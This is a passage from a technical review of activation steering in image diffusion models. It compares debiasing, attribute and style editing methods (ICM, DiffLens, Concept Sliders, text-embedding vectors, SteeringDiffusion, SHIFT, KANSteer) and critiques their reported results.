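That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. Both layers add their output to the same running features, one directly after the other. A vector added to either output ends up in almost the same place, so it would be surprising if position alone made such a difference. The vectors also differ, because each comes from a probe on its own layer's activations. The cross-attention output may be a poor place to learn a vector for gender. Adding the self-attention vector after cross-attention would distinguish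 between the two explanations.

The fine-tuning results were less consistent. Training the self-attention layers did better than training the cross-attention layers for gender (0.463 against 0.535) but worse for age (0.770 against 0.681) and race (0.524 against 0.449). If the self-attention layers alone determined these attributes, we would expect training them to work better for all three.

### ICM against the bottleneck methods

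The main comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four prompts (for a doctor, a firefighter, a nurse and a receptionist) and 500 images per prompt. Each score is the fairness discrepancy averaged over the prompts. The gender split in the fourth column is calculated from the score.

| Method | Where it acts | Gender | Gender split | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nowhere | 0.564 | 90:10 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
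| Offset trained with CLIP | Bottleneck | 0.408 | 79:21 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| Distribution guidance | Bottleneck | 0.222 | 66:34 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Vector learned from generated images | Bottleneck | 0.305 | 72:28 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| DiffLens | Bottleneck | 0.046 | 53:47 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 0.050 | 54:46 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| ICM steering | Two to four self-attention layers | 0.087 | 56:44 | 0.133 | 0.266 |

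Zaleska and colleagues claim better debiasing than existing methods, but these numbers don't support that. DiffLens does best on gender and age. The single learned vector of Li and colleagues does best on race and nearly best on age. If one racial group dominates and the others share the rest equally, Li and colleagues' race score of 0.175 means that the largest group makes up about 40 percent of the images, compared with 48 percent for ICM and 60 percent for DiffLens.

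ICM's strength is that its worst score, 0.266, is better than every other method's worst score. It also scores well on preserving the original image, with a CLIP-I of 0.920 for age, against 0.878 for DiffLens. But ICM picks young, adult or old at random and adds no vector for "adult", so a third of the images should be identical to the originals. Without them, its average would be about 0.88, the same as for DiffLens.

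The differences on gender are smaller than they appear. ICM and DiffLens both choose the direction at random for a whole batch, so chance would leave the result uneven even if every vector worked perfectly. With a separate coin toss for each of the 500 images, the expected FD is about 0.025, but with one toss for every ten images it is about 0.08, close to ICM's actual score. Zaleska and colleagues don't give their batch size, so chance could account for much of the gap between 0.046 and 0.087. A batch-wide choice also means that someone who asks for four doctors at once gets four women or four men.

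Zaleska and colleagues copied all the figures for the rival methods from Shi and colleagues, who had tested those methods against their own. Distribution guidance looks much weaker here than in the original work by Parihar and colleagues, where it scored 0.015 for doctors and 0.093 for firefighters. The two studies used different classifiers and wordings, and this one added two occupations that Stable Diffusion draws mostly as women. But their scores differ even for the uncorrected model, which Parihar and colleagues scored at 0.355 for doctors and 0.235 for firefighters.

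The image-quality scores can't resolve the question either. DiffLens's age correction improves FID from 120.06 for the unedited model to 99.17. But the reference set is a varied collection of real faces, so adding children and old people brings the generated set closer to it even if no single image looks better.

The table is weak evidence about where to add a vector, because the methods also differ in how they find their vectors. Of the four bottleneck methods, DiffLens and the vector learned from generated images each beat ICM on two attributes, while the other two do worse than ICM on all three. Such different results from the same layer suggest that the quality of the vector matters more than moving it by a layer or two. For a new attribute in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the middle block is still a sensible first choice, and the second decoder block is the next place to try.

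### Choosing layers in SDXL

SDXL has 70 self-attention layers, ten of them in its middle block, so there are more layers to choose from. Zaleska and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces an image of Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They trained probes to tell Obama from the others, ranked the layers, and steered 100 images towards Obama.

| Layers that receive the vector | Images classified as Obama | Classifier's average confidence | CLIP-I |
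|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.917 | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.838 | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.879 | 0.779 |

Adding the vector to the top 20 layers works almost as well as adding it to all 70 and damages the images much less. The middle block has 10 layers, so at least 10 of the top 20 are outside it.

The comparison between the best 20 layers and the random 20 is the most useful because both groups receive the same number of additions. But it lacks a baseline, since some of the 100 images would have shown Obama without any addition. If a third would have, the best layers converted about 75 percent of the remaining images and the random layers about 27 percent. The random layers had a higher CLIP-I because they left more images unchanged.

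Steering all 70 layers adds the vector 3.5 times as often as steering 20, so some of the damage may come from the greater total strength. A fair test would reduce α for the 70-layer edit until the success rates match, then compare the images.

*One-Step is Enough* (2024) trains sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, the distilled version of SDXL, one for each block that contains cross-attention. Each autoencoder takes its block's update (output minus input), so the features describe only what that block adds. The training activations come from a single denoising step for each of 1.5 million image captions. Every position in a block's grid uses the same autoencoder, so a feature's vector can be added anywhere in the image.

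*One-Step is Enough* tested whether features from one step are useful over several by measuring how much of the variation in new activations the autoencoders could reconstruct, for 100 images from SDXL Turbo with four steps and 100 from the original SDXL. The study then continued with four-step SDXL Turbo. Its features need no labels in advance, whereas ICM needs a classifier for every attribute, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature does, as *CASL* points out. A block's update also mixes the contributions of self-attention and cross-attention, so we can't tell from these features which of the two matters more.

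### Choices the prompt leaves open

Zaleska and colleagues suspected that generating a man from the prompt "a photo of a person" produces different activations than generating one from "a photo of a man". They trained probes to tell the two cases apart. On new images, the probes were right 62 percent of the time for men, 71 percent for women and 89 percent for younger people, but only 57 percent for sad people, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

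They conclude that the model uses a different mechanism when the prompt specifies the attribute. The probes show only that the activations differ, which has simpler possible explanations. The text encoder's output differs between the two cases, and prompting for "a younger person" may also produce people who look younger than those who come out young without being prompted.

With all other settings equal, vectors from unspecific and explicit prompts steered gender about equally well, with FDs of 0.089 and 0.087. The unspecific prompts preserved the images better, with a CLIP-I of 0.883 against 0.850. Oddly, ICM's gender scores in the main comparison are identical to those of the explicit prompts, even though the method is meant to learn from choices the prompt leaves open. The unspecific prompts would have given a slightly better picture of the method.

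Explicit prompts are sometimes unavoidable. Stable Diffusion rarely generates old people unprompted, so Zaleska and colleagues added prompts such as "a person with gray hair" to collect enough examples. A vector learned from these examples may well add gray hair along with age.

### Steering under classifier-free guidance

Because classifier-free guidance needs one pass with the prompt and one without it, anyone adding a vector has to decide which pass receives it. ICM adds it only to the pass with the prompt. Zaleska and colleagues give no reason, but the guidance formula suggests one. If the vector shifts the estimate with the prompt by Δ_y and the estimate without it by Δ_∅, the combined estimate shifts by

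s Δ_y + (1 − s) Δ_∅

where s is the guidance scale. Suppose s is 7.5 and the vector causes the same shift Δ in any pass that receives it.

| Pass that receives the vector | Shift in the combined estimate |
|---|---|
| With the prompt only | 7.5Δ |
| Both | Δ |
| Without the prompt only | −6.5Δ |

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the noise estimates made with and without the prompt. Adding a "woman" vector only in the pass with the prompt makes it part of that difference, as if "woman" were in the prompt. Adding the vector in both passes mostly cancels it out of the difference, and adding it only in the pass without the prompt pushes the image in the opposite direction.

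The amplification may help to explain why ICM doesn't need the asymmetric rule of Kwon and colleagues. In the middle of a 50-step run, asymmetric injection moves the image about ten times as far as symmetric injection. Steering only the prompt's pass amplifies the edit 7.5 times without a third run of the network, but it amplifies side effects by the same factor. The strength of the edit also depends on the guidance scale, so raising s from 7.5 to 10 makes the edit a third stronger at the same α. A published strength such as α = 10 is therefore usable only if the guidance scale and the choice of pass are also given.

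## Steering compared with prompts, text embeddings and small adapters

Stable Diffusion users can ask for an older person in the prompt, so a steering vector is worth using only if it does something better than a prompt or another control that takes similar effort. To make a person older, a user can change the prompt, add a vector to the text embedding, copy attention maps from another run, apply a low-rank adapter (a small trained addition to the network's weights), or add a vector to the U-Net's activations.

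| Control | Where the signal enters | Continuous strength | Preparation for each attribute | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Text encoder, then every cross-attention layer | No | None | None |
| Vector in the text embedding | Between the text encoder and the cross-attention layers | Yes | Pairs of prompts, sometimes training | None |
| Copied attention maps | Inside the cross-attention layers | Only once the new word is in the prompt | None | A second run |
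| Low-rank adapter | Weights of many U-Net layers | Yes | Training | Almost none |
| Activation addition | Output of the chosen U-Net layers | Yes | Finding a vector | None, or a second pass per edited step with Asyrp |

The first three controls need a text input, so they can't work in a face model that takes no prompt. Adapters and activation vectors can work there because every model has weights and activations.

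### A new prompt

Editing a prompt, for example from "a photo of a person" to "a photo of an old person", and sampling again from the same starting noise often changes more than the intended attribute. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) replaced "lemon cake" with "pumpkin cake" and got a cake with a completely different geometry. Adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape.

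Even a small change in the noise estimate during the first few denoising steps can lead to a different composition. An edit meant to make a person look old can therefore produce an old person who is probably not the person in the original image.

Delaying the prompt change avoids much of this. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changed "a photo of person" to "a photo of person with smile". Using the new prompt at every step produced a different person. Switching to it at 0.7T, after 15 of 50 steps with the neutral prompt, kept the same person and added a smile. Zaleska and colleagues also wait 15 steps before they add their activation vectors, so some of the apparent precision of steering may come from its timing, which a prompt edit can also use. An age edit can probably start later, since Görgün and colleagues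 could still add age around the middle of the run.

A switch is all or nothing, so Wu and colleagues also mixed the two text embeddings:

c_t = λ_t c⁽¹⁾ + (1 − λ_t) c⁽⁰⁾

Here c⁽⁰⁾ is the neutral embedding, c⁽¹⁾ is the embedding with the attribute, and λ_t is the weight for step t. Training adjusts only these 50 weights. It uses a directional CLIP loss like that of Kwon and colleagues, plus a penalty on changes in the features that an image-recognition network extracts. Weights learned on one image also worked on others.

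The attributes that worked include "young", "tanned" and several expressions. Hats, earrings and hair colours failed because editing them also changed other things, such as the person's identity. Bottleneck vectors have almost the opposite weakness, since they can add glasses but seldom change the overall style.

Wu and colleagues also asked raters to compare mixed-prompt edits of 20 face photographs and 20 churches with edits by DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model. The comparison covered eight attributes, not including age. Raters mostly preferred the mixed prompts for six of them and DiffusionCLIP for the other two, sketches and Pixar characters.

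### A direction in the text embedding

The mixture above equals c⁽⁰⁾ + λ_t (c⁽¹⁾ − c⁽⁰⁾), the neutral embedding plus a multiple of the difference between the two embeddings. This is activation addition applied to the text encoder's output instead of inside the U-Net.

Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, add the difference to a single word. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so its vector for "person" already reflects any adjective in front of it. They compute

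Δe = e_person("an old person") − e_person("a young person")

where e_person is the vector for the word "person" in each phrase. They average Δe over many such pairs and add αΔe to the vector for "person" in a new prompt. At α = 0 the image is the original one, and a larger α makes the person older by degrees for which there are no adjectives.

This subtraction gives zero at the noun if the description comes after it. In "person wearing a colorful outfit", the encoder computes the vector for "person" without using the words that follow, so adding the outfit doesn't change it.

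Changing one word can be enough because the embedding spreads information over several words. As related evidence, *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that removing one word's embedding from a prompt left the overall content of the image unchanged.

Text embeddings have one vector per word, so a user can change the vector for "woman" to age the woman in a picture without aging the man beside her. An activation vector added at every position, like those of Zaleska and colleagues, would presumably age both. To age only the woman with an activation vector, the user would have to know where in the picture she will appear. Editing the text embedding isn't perfectly selective either, because diffusion models sometimes give one person's attributes to another.

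The simple subtraction has side effects. When Baumann and colleagues changed the apparent price of a car, the car also turned to face the other way. They therefore developed a second version that trains Δe. The model generates a picture of a person, noise is added back by the usual formula, and the model predicts the clean image three times: with the original prompt (x̂), with "old" in the prompt (x̂₊) and with "young" (x̂₋). The training target is

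x̂ + α (x̂₊ − x̂₋)

and training adjusts Δe until adding αΔe to the embedding brings the model's prediction close to this target. Random values of α teach it a whole range of strengths.

On SDXL, with 100 images per attribute and strength, the trained and untrained vectors increased an attribute about equally well. When decreasing an attribute, the untrained vectors changed much more of the image for the same change in the attribute.

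Even the trained vector can affect more than the intended part of the image. When Baumann and colleagues made a woman on a sofa look older, the sofa and the plants behind her changed too, because the model has learned to associate certain rooms with certain people. Leaving out the vector in the first few denoising steps reduced these changes without adding computation. Varying α continuously also doesn't guarantee that the image will change smoothly. In related experiments with large edits, they saw the image change abruptly over a short part of the range.

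Text vectors add almost no computation, since the U-Net runs exactly as often as before. Asyrp needs a second U-Net pass in every edited step, although the comparison table by Baumann and colleagues lists its extra computation as about zero. Text vectors learned on SDXL also worked without retraining in other models that share one of its text encoders, whereas a bottleneck vector has to fit the activations of one particular U-Net.

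Later methods also steer through the text, but they obtain the control signal in different ways. Prompt Sliders, which *FreeSliders* (2025) uses as a baseline, train one new embedding per concept. *Text Slider* (2025) trains an adapter on the text encoder alone, without running the diffusion model, which saves training time and memory. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) needs no training. Its edits succeeded moderately often with the Flux.dev generator and more often with Qwen-Image, a stronger editing model, so how well this kind of control works depends partly on the generator.

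### Copying attention maps

Prompt-to-Prompt, the method of Hertz and colleagues, keeps the new prompt but takes the layout from the original picture. For each word, the cross-attention weights at all positions form a map, and the map for "person" is strongest where the person is. The method works as follows:

1. Run the original and the new prompt side by side from the same starting noise.
2. At each step, copy the maps for the words that both prompts share from the original run into the new one.
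3. Let the new word, "old", keep its own map.
4. Take the values, which carry the content of the words, from the new prompt.
5. Stop copying at a chosen timestep τ, so that the remaining steps can change the shape where necessary.

Steps 2 and 4 together separate where a word acts from what it contributes. Ending the copying of attention maps earlier gives the new prompt more influence, while copying them throughout the run can prevent the edit. When Hertz and colleagues replaced "bicycle" with "car" and copied the maps at every denoising step, the picture still showed a bicycle.

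The method changes a word's strength by multiplying its map by a factor between −2 and 2. This works for "old" once the word is in the prompt, but Baumann and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably give a continuous path from the original picture. A likely reason is that setting the factor to zero removes only what the image takes directly from "old". The vector for "person" still carries information about the adjective, so the image doesn't return to the original.

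The method requires a second run, although both runs can share a batch. Hertz and colleagues developed it on Imagen, Google's text-to-image system, and their evidence consists of example images.

### A low-rank adapter with a dial

An adapter changes the weights of the U-Net instead of its input. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a layer's weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + αBA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and α sets the strength. A layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has about 1.6 million weights, while B and A together have 10,240 at rank 4. The original weights stay frozen, and α = 0 gives back the original model.

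This is closer to activation addition than it looks. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the layer's output for an input h becomes

W₀h + α (a·h) b

The rank-one adapter adds a fixed direction b, as steering does, but the amount depends on how well the input matches a, whereas steering adds the same amount for every input. An adapter can therefore learn to act only where the input contains a face, and with a higher rank it can add different directions for different inputs. However, it needs training.

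Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained such adapters for single attributes. For age, the adapted model learns to estimate the noise for "person" as

ε(person) + η Σ_p [ε(old p) − ε(young p)]

where η is a fixed strength and p runs over descriptions that should stay the same, such as the names of races. If "old person" gives more white men than "young person" does, the simple difference between the two estimates will contain race and gender as well as age. Naming the race on both sides cancels much of it.

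The target has the same form as the one Baumann and colleagues use for text vectors. Both methods distil nearly the same difference between prompts, but Baumann and colleagues distil it into the vector for one word rather than into the weights of the U-Net.

Gandikota and colleagues leave the adapter off for the first sampling steps. Switching it on between t = 850 and t = 750 gave the best balance between a strong edit and a stable layout. Delaying it also let them use larger values of α before the image lost coherence.

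The paper's main comparison includes age. Prompt composition, one of the paper's own baselines, starts with the ordinary prompt and adds the guidance from "old person". "Attribute change" is the increase in CLIP similarity to a description of the edit, and LPIPS measures the overall change to the image. The last column gives the share of 2,500 images in which the person's race or gender changed.

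| Method | Attribute change | LPIPS | Race or gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Prompt composition | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Concept Slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Slider trained without the protected descriptions | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Slider trained without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The edits aren't equally strong, but that hardly affects this comparison, because the full slider changes age the most and everything else the least. In the fourth row, the slider without the protected descriptions changes race or gender about as often as prompt composition does, and its LPIPS is higher. Most of the full slider's advantage therefore comes from what it learned to keep constant, not from editing the weights. A text vector or a bottleneck vector trained on the same target might benefit just as much. Someone who only has a prompt can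 try a simpler version by stating the person's race and gender in it.

The slider's lead over prompt composition was smaller for three other attributes. For example, the two methods changed the sky almost equally (1.56 and 1.55), and LPIPS was 0.13 for the slider and 0.14 for composition.

Gandikota and colleagues also trained sliders on pairs of images, which helps when there is no good word for the attribute. One pair might show the same face with small eyes and with large ones. Their example images combine up to 50 sliders without an obvious loss of quality. *SliderEdit* (2025), however, lists entangled attributes and poor results with several edits among the limitations of this family of methods.

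### Scaling and shifting the activations

Of these studies, only *SteeringDiffusion*, a 2026 preprint by Wu and Summa, directly compares activation control with LoRA when both preserve the original picture nearly equally well. It concerns artistic style rather than age.

The method isn't pure activation addition. It first averages the prompt's text vectors and passes the result through a small network, which produces a code v of about 16 numbers. At each of nine blocks in the middle and the decoder of the U-Net, it then adds

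s f(t) (γ(v) ⊙ h̃ + β(v))

to the activation. h̃ is the activation after a normalisation layer has brought its channels to a standard scale, and ⊙ means that each channel is multiplied by its own number. The β(v) term is an ordinary steering vector, except that it depends on the prompt. The γ(v) term strengthens or weakens what is already in each channel. The factor s is the user's dial, and the gate f(t) is a fixed curve that stays low in the early steps and rises towards the end of the run.

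γ and β start at zero, so the untrained module changes nothing, and s = 0 always restores the original model. Training uses the ordinary denoising loss on about 250 paintings per style and takes about 20 minutes on one RTX A6000 graphics card. The module has 0.88 million parameters, a thousandth of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

For the comparison, Wu and Summa trained a LoRA of similar size on the same Art Nouveau paintings. They then picked settings at which both methods preserved the original picture about equally well, as measured by CLIP-I. Style shift is the increase in CLIP similarity to the average painting in the style.

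| CLIP-I, steering | CLIP-I, LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA | Steering's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 33% |
| 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 | 41% |
| 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 | 80% |

The first two rows are well matched on CLIP-I. In the third, steering changed the picture more than LoRA did, which allowed a larger style shift. Interpolating between the second and third rows gives steering a style shift of about 0.042 at LoRA's CLIP-I of 0.877, which reduces its lead from 80 to about 67 percent. That lead is still large, although the scores differ by less than 0.02.

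Steering's lead over LoRA may not come from acting on activations. Wu and Summa gave both methods the same data, training budget and optimiser, but they describe the late-step gate only for steering. In their ablation, removing the gate damaged the content at high strengths, and increasing the strength no longer always gave more style. They report the same problem for LoRA and attribute it to changing the weights. But Gandikota and colleagues widened the usable range of their adapters just by switching them on later, so a LoRA with the same gate might close part of the gap.

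When SteeringDiffusion used its gate, every increase in s gave more style and less similarity to the original in four styles. The pattern also held in SDXL, but the same style shift reduced similarity more. For Art Nouveau, a style shift of 0.024 left CLIP-I at 0.83 in SDXL, compared with 0.93 in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Wu and Summa also test a single fixed direction extracted from the changes that the trained module makes, which is closer to ordinary steering. At the same CLIP-I, this direction produced about 69 percent of the full method's style shift. The rest seems to come from making the code depend on the prompt and from scaling the channels. They warn that the fixed direction disturbed the sampling path much more than the full method did, judging by how poorly DDIM inversion recovered the starting noise.

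Skip injection blends skip features from a picture in the target style into the run. SteeringDiffusion gave a similar style shift (0.025 against 0.022) at a CLIP-I of about 0.88. SteeringDiffusion also preserved structure much better, with an LPIPS of 0.14 compared with 0.40 for skip injection. Its style shift of 0.025 is oddly low, since steering reached 0.0449 at a similar CLIP-I in the comparison with LoRA. The two tests probably used different settings.

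The reported difference in speed, 49 milliseconds per image against 2.2 seconds, is doubtful. At 30 steps per image, each step would have to take less than 2 milliseconds, on a card that needs 92 milliseconds for a training step. If 49 milliseconds is the time for one step, a whole image takes about 1.5 seconds and the advantage is small.

Nearly all of these results rest on CLIP scores, and there was no study with human raters. They also don't show how well the method would make a person look older. Wu and Summa limit their claims to style, and a gate that suppresses the early steps suits texture better than the shape of a face. The gate would probably have to open earlier for age edits.

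### Real photographs

To edit a person in a photograph, all five controls first require starting noise that reproduces the photograph. DDIM inversion can find this noise, but it is less reliable in text-to-image models than in face models because classifier-free guidance amplifies its small errors. Hertz and colleagues found that lowering the guidance scale improved the reconstruction but limited how much they could edit. They also used the attention maps as a mask to restore the parts of the photograph that weren't supposed to change.

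Wu and colleagues correct the error at each step. During reconstruction, they record the difference between each step's result and the corresponding noisy image from inversion, and they add the same corrections when they sample with the new text. Sampling with the old text and these corrections returns the photograph exactly. Gandikota and colleagues use null-text inversion, which adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt until guided sampling reproduces the photograph.

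Editing a photograph with a bottleneck vector is easier in a face model without prompts, because there is no guidance to amplify inversion errors. But the photograph has to look like the model's training images, which usually show one centred face.

Newer editors avoid the problem by taking the photograph as an input, together with an instruction such as "make this person older". SliderEdit trains adapters to suppress individual instructions, so the strength of each one can be adjusted without separate training for every attribute. It reports much better results on photographs than earlier sliders. For a single photograph, an editor of this kind now seems more practical than inversion followed by steering. SliderEdit's controls are still imperfect, and *SliderEdit++* (2026) aims to make them smoother, more consistent and more independent of one another.

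### When a vector is worth finding

A prompt is enough to generate a new picture of an older person. If the user has already generated someone and wants to keep the same person, the next method to try is switching the prompt after the first third of the denoising run, which adds no computation. A vector added to the text embedding also lets the user adjust the strength of the edit continuously and apply it to one person among several. It adds no computation during sampling either, so it is a strong baseline for activation addition in any model that takes text.

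Activation vectors have a clearer advantage where text is unavailable or insufficient. In models without prompts, they are among the few controls available. They can also represent attributes that are easier to show than to describe, such as background blur, for which Wang and colleagues learned a vector from photographs. Adapters trained on image pairs can do this too, but a vector can be computed by subtracting average activations. When a prompt doesn't specify an attribute, as "doctor" doesn't specify age, a vector can change the mix of people generated without rewriting the prompt.

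The best direct evidence on age comes from this last use. Zaleska and colleagues trained a LoRA on a few attention layers instead of steering them, and measured a fairness discrepancy for age of 0.681, compared with 0.133 for steering, at about the same similarity to the original images. But the task was easier for steering, because the software picks the age group for each batch, while the LoRA has to produce a varied mix from the same prompt every time without that help. The result shows that steering is a good way to balance a set of images, but it doesn't show that steering ages an individual face better.

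None of these studies compares a prompt, a text vector, an adapter and an activation vector on the same people at equal edit strength and preservation. Wu and Summa match preservation, but only for style and without a text control. Baumann and colleagues plot attribute change against change in the image or the person's identity, which suits this comparison, but they compare only variants of their own method.

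Extending that plot to the other controls would resolve much of this comparison. The test would apply each control to the same 100 or so generated people, starting at the same timestep, and raise its strength in small steps. An age estimator and a face-recognition network would score every image. At, say, 20 added years, the best control is the one that keeps the face most recognisable. Using the same starting timestep matters as much as matching the strength, because a late start alone makes prompts, text vectors and adapters more precise.

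## The same technique in image generators without a U-Net

Activation addition also works in diffusion transformers. These models generate images by repeatedly denoising noise, as U-Nets do, but the standard designs have no bottleneck or long skip connections. A steering problem that occurs only in U-Nets may therefore come from their architecture, but that architecture can't be the only cause of a problem that also occurs in diffusion transformers.

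### Which generators use which network

*Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) covers both Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, which use U-Nets, and Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, FLUX.1 and Hunyuan-DiT, which use transformers. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), developers moved from U-Nets to transformers because transformers improve more predictably with more computation. The survey also describes generators that produce an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text.

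*Image Generation Models* (2026) likewise reports a general shift to transformers. It adds that large companies now publish fewer details, so outsiders often can't tell what a commercial generator contains. Researchers still use U-Nets. For example, *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (July 2026) tests its method on SDXL, a U-Net model that it calls a common benchmark.

### Inside a diffusion transformer

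A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches and turns each into a vector called a token. For a 1024×1024 image, FLUX.1 has 4,096 image tokens of 3,072 numbers each in every block. Each block adds its result to the tokens, so the tokens form a residual stream like a language model's. Early features reach later blocks only through this stream, so no skip connection carries them around a vector added to it.

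FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process a stream of text tokens alongside the image tokens. The two kinds of token attend to each other in the same layers, which is why methods built around a U-Net's separate cross-attention transfer poorly, according to *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026). In FLUX.1, the first 19 blocks keep the two streams apart and the other 38 process them together. If a vector goes only into the text stream, the image stream at first carries unedited features past the edit, somewhat as skip connections do in a U-Net.

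These models also mix picture and noise more simply, as x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tn, with t running from 1 to 0. The network estimates the velocity v, which is the noise minus the picture, and a step from t to a lower level t′ is

x_t′ = x_t − (t − t′) v

A shift Δv changes the predicted picture by −tΔv and the predicted noise by (1 − t)Δv. In a step from t = 0.50 to t = 0.48, these changes move the next latent by −0.26Δv and +0.24Δv, which leaves −0.02Δv. Under the same assumptions as for a U-Net, a constant shift adds up to −Δv over a full run. The same kind of cancellation led Kwon and colleagues to Asyrp, but the three steering studies below still use ordinary steps, and their edits work.

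### Vectors from the first step

In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) compute vectors from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". They run FLUX.1 on both prompts from the same starting noise and record the text tokens after each of the first 19 blocks. They then average the differences over all the pairs, which gives a separate vector for each block and text position. They use 20 pairs for an object and 135 for nudity. Subtracting the vectors removes the concept, and adding them inserts it.

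The strength of the edit depends on how closely the prompt relates to the concept and on a classifier that tests for the concept in the current activations. After the edit, SHIFT scales each token back to its original length, as the length-preserving edits in h-space do. It also steers a single summary vector of the prompt, which FLUX.1 uses alongside the text tokens.

Konovalova and colleagues argue for editing the stream itself, not just what a block adds to it. Suppose a number in the stream is 2 without the concept and 5 with it, and the block then adds 1 without the concept and 3 with it. The outputs are 3 and 8. Starting from the run without the concept, replacing only the block's addition gives 2 + 3 = 5, while adding the difference between the two outputs gives 3 + 5 = 8, the same as the output with the concept. This is exact for one block, but SHIFT steers 19 blocks, and the earlier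 additions have already supplied part of the difference that is added at the later ones.

On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 612 exposed body parts without steering, 342 with the best rival method and 105 with SHIFT. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed, with an FID of 31.91 against 31.63. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts mention nudity in any form, so SHIFT isn't simply filtering keywords.

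They tested the timing by removing the cartoon dog Snoopy from images that FLUX.1 schnell, the distilled version, makes in four steps. Lower similarity means better removal.

| Steps in which the text tokens receive a vector | Vector | CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" |
|---|---|---|
| No steering at all | None | 28.0 |
| None, only the summary vector steered | None | 26.5 |
| First two | From the first step | 18.8 |
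| Last two | From the first step | 26.5 |
| All four | From the first step | 18.7 |
| All four | A separate one for each step | 18.7 |

Steering the text tokens in the last two steps adds nothing to the effect of the summary vector alone. A separate vector for each step doesn't help either, much as Kwon and colleagues found for ordinary face attributes.

Konovalova and colleagues call this temporal invariance, but they measured some drift in the direction, mostly in the last two steps. They cite an analysis in which the text stream's share of the influence on the output falls from 89.9 percent in the first step to 5.4 percent in the fourth. A shared vector seems to work because it is inaccurate mainly in the steps where the text stream has little influence.

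First-step vectors also work in FLUX.1 dev, the 28-step version, where they reduced detections from 605 to 152. Vectors taken from the four-step version reduced them to 156. The 28-step runs didn't test a separate vector for each step, so the evidence that a single vector works as well as one per step comes from a run with very few steps.

### Whether one straight direction is enough

Most of the evidence that h-space is linear consists of pictures. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Butt, Skierś and colleagues compared the activations themselves for ten concepts in FLUX.1, each with five ordered levels. For age, they used prompts for a preteen, a teenager, a young adult, a middle-aged man and an elderly man, all with the same starting noise.

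If age were a straight direction, the middle three levels would lie on the line between the first and the last. For most concepts, the perpendicular part of the displacement was more than 0.7 times the length of the whole. Butt and colleagues conclude that at most 30 percent lies along the line. If 0.7 is a ratio of lengths, as their term "residual norm" implies, the limit is about 71 percent by the Pythagorean theorem, so the path does bend, but less sharply than they suggest.

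Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve g through the levels. A small network assigns each activation a position z on the curve, and steering by an amount α adds

g(z + α) − g(z)

If the curve is straight, the edit adds the usual fixed vector times α. If it bends, the added vector depends on the starting image, such as how old the person already looks. They learned the curve from one-step runs and reused it unchanged with more steps. The table compares it with a single straight direction fitted to the same levels. FID here compares the images with ones made directly from the prompts.

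| Model | Directional CLIP, straight | Directional CLIP, curve | FID, straight | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1 dev, 50 steps | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

The straight direction falls short even with one step and no U-Net, so neither repeated denoising nor the U-Net is the cause. For age, the straight direction reaches an old face, but the face stays young at first and then changes abruptly. A fixed vector therefore works almost as well for anyone who only needs "young" and "old".

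The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using a curve instead of a straight line. KANSteer finds a position on the curve for each patch, so different patches receive different vectors, whereas the straight baseline adds the same vector everywhere. A baseline that varied the amount of the straight direction by patch would separate the two effects. The fitted curve also leaves 47 percent of the variation in new one-step activations unexplained, compared with 62 percent for the line.

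A few patches have activations 120 to 160 times as long as the median, a problem that seems specific to transformers. Removing what the block adds to these patches has no visible effect, but they would dominate the fit, so Butt and colleagues discard the longest 1 percent of activations.

### Reproducing reinforcement learning with constant vectors

Developers often improve a trained image generator with reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, a program scores them, and training changes the weights to raise the score. The program may check whether requested words appear correctly in the image, or predict which image people would prefer. Rendering requested words seems to need a different change for every prompt.

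In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) show that constant vectors can produce most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they add one vector to all image tokens and another to all text tokens after each block. They use separate vectors for the first and second halves of the 40 steps, and for the passes with and without the prompt. The vectors contain 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the adapter trained with reinforcement learning.

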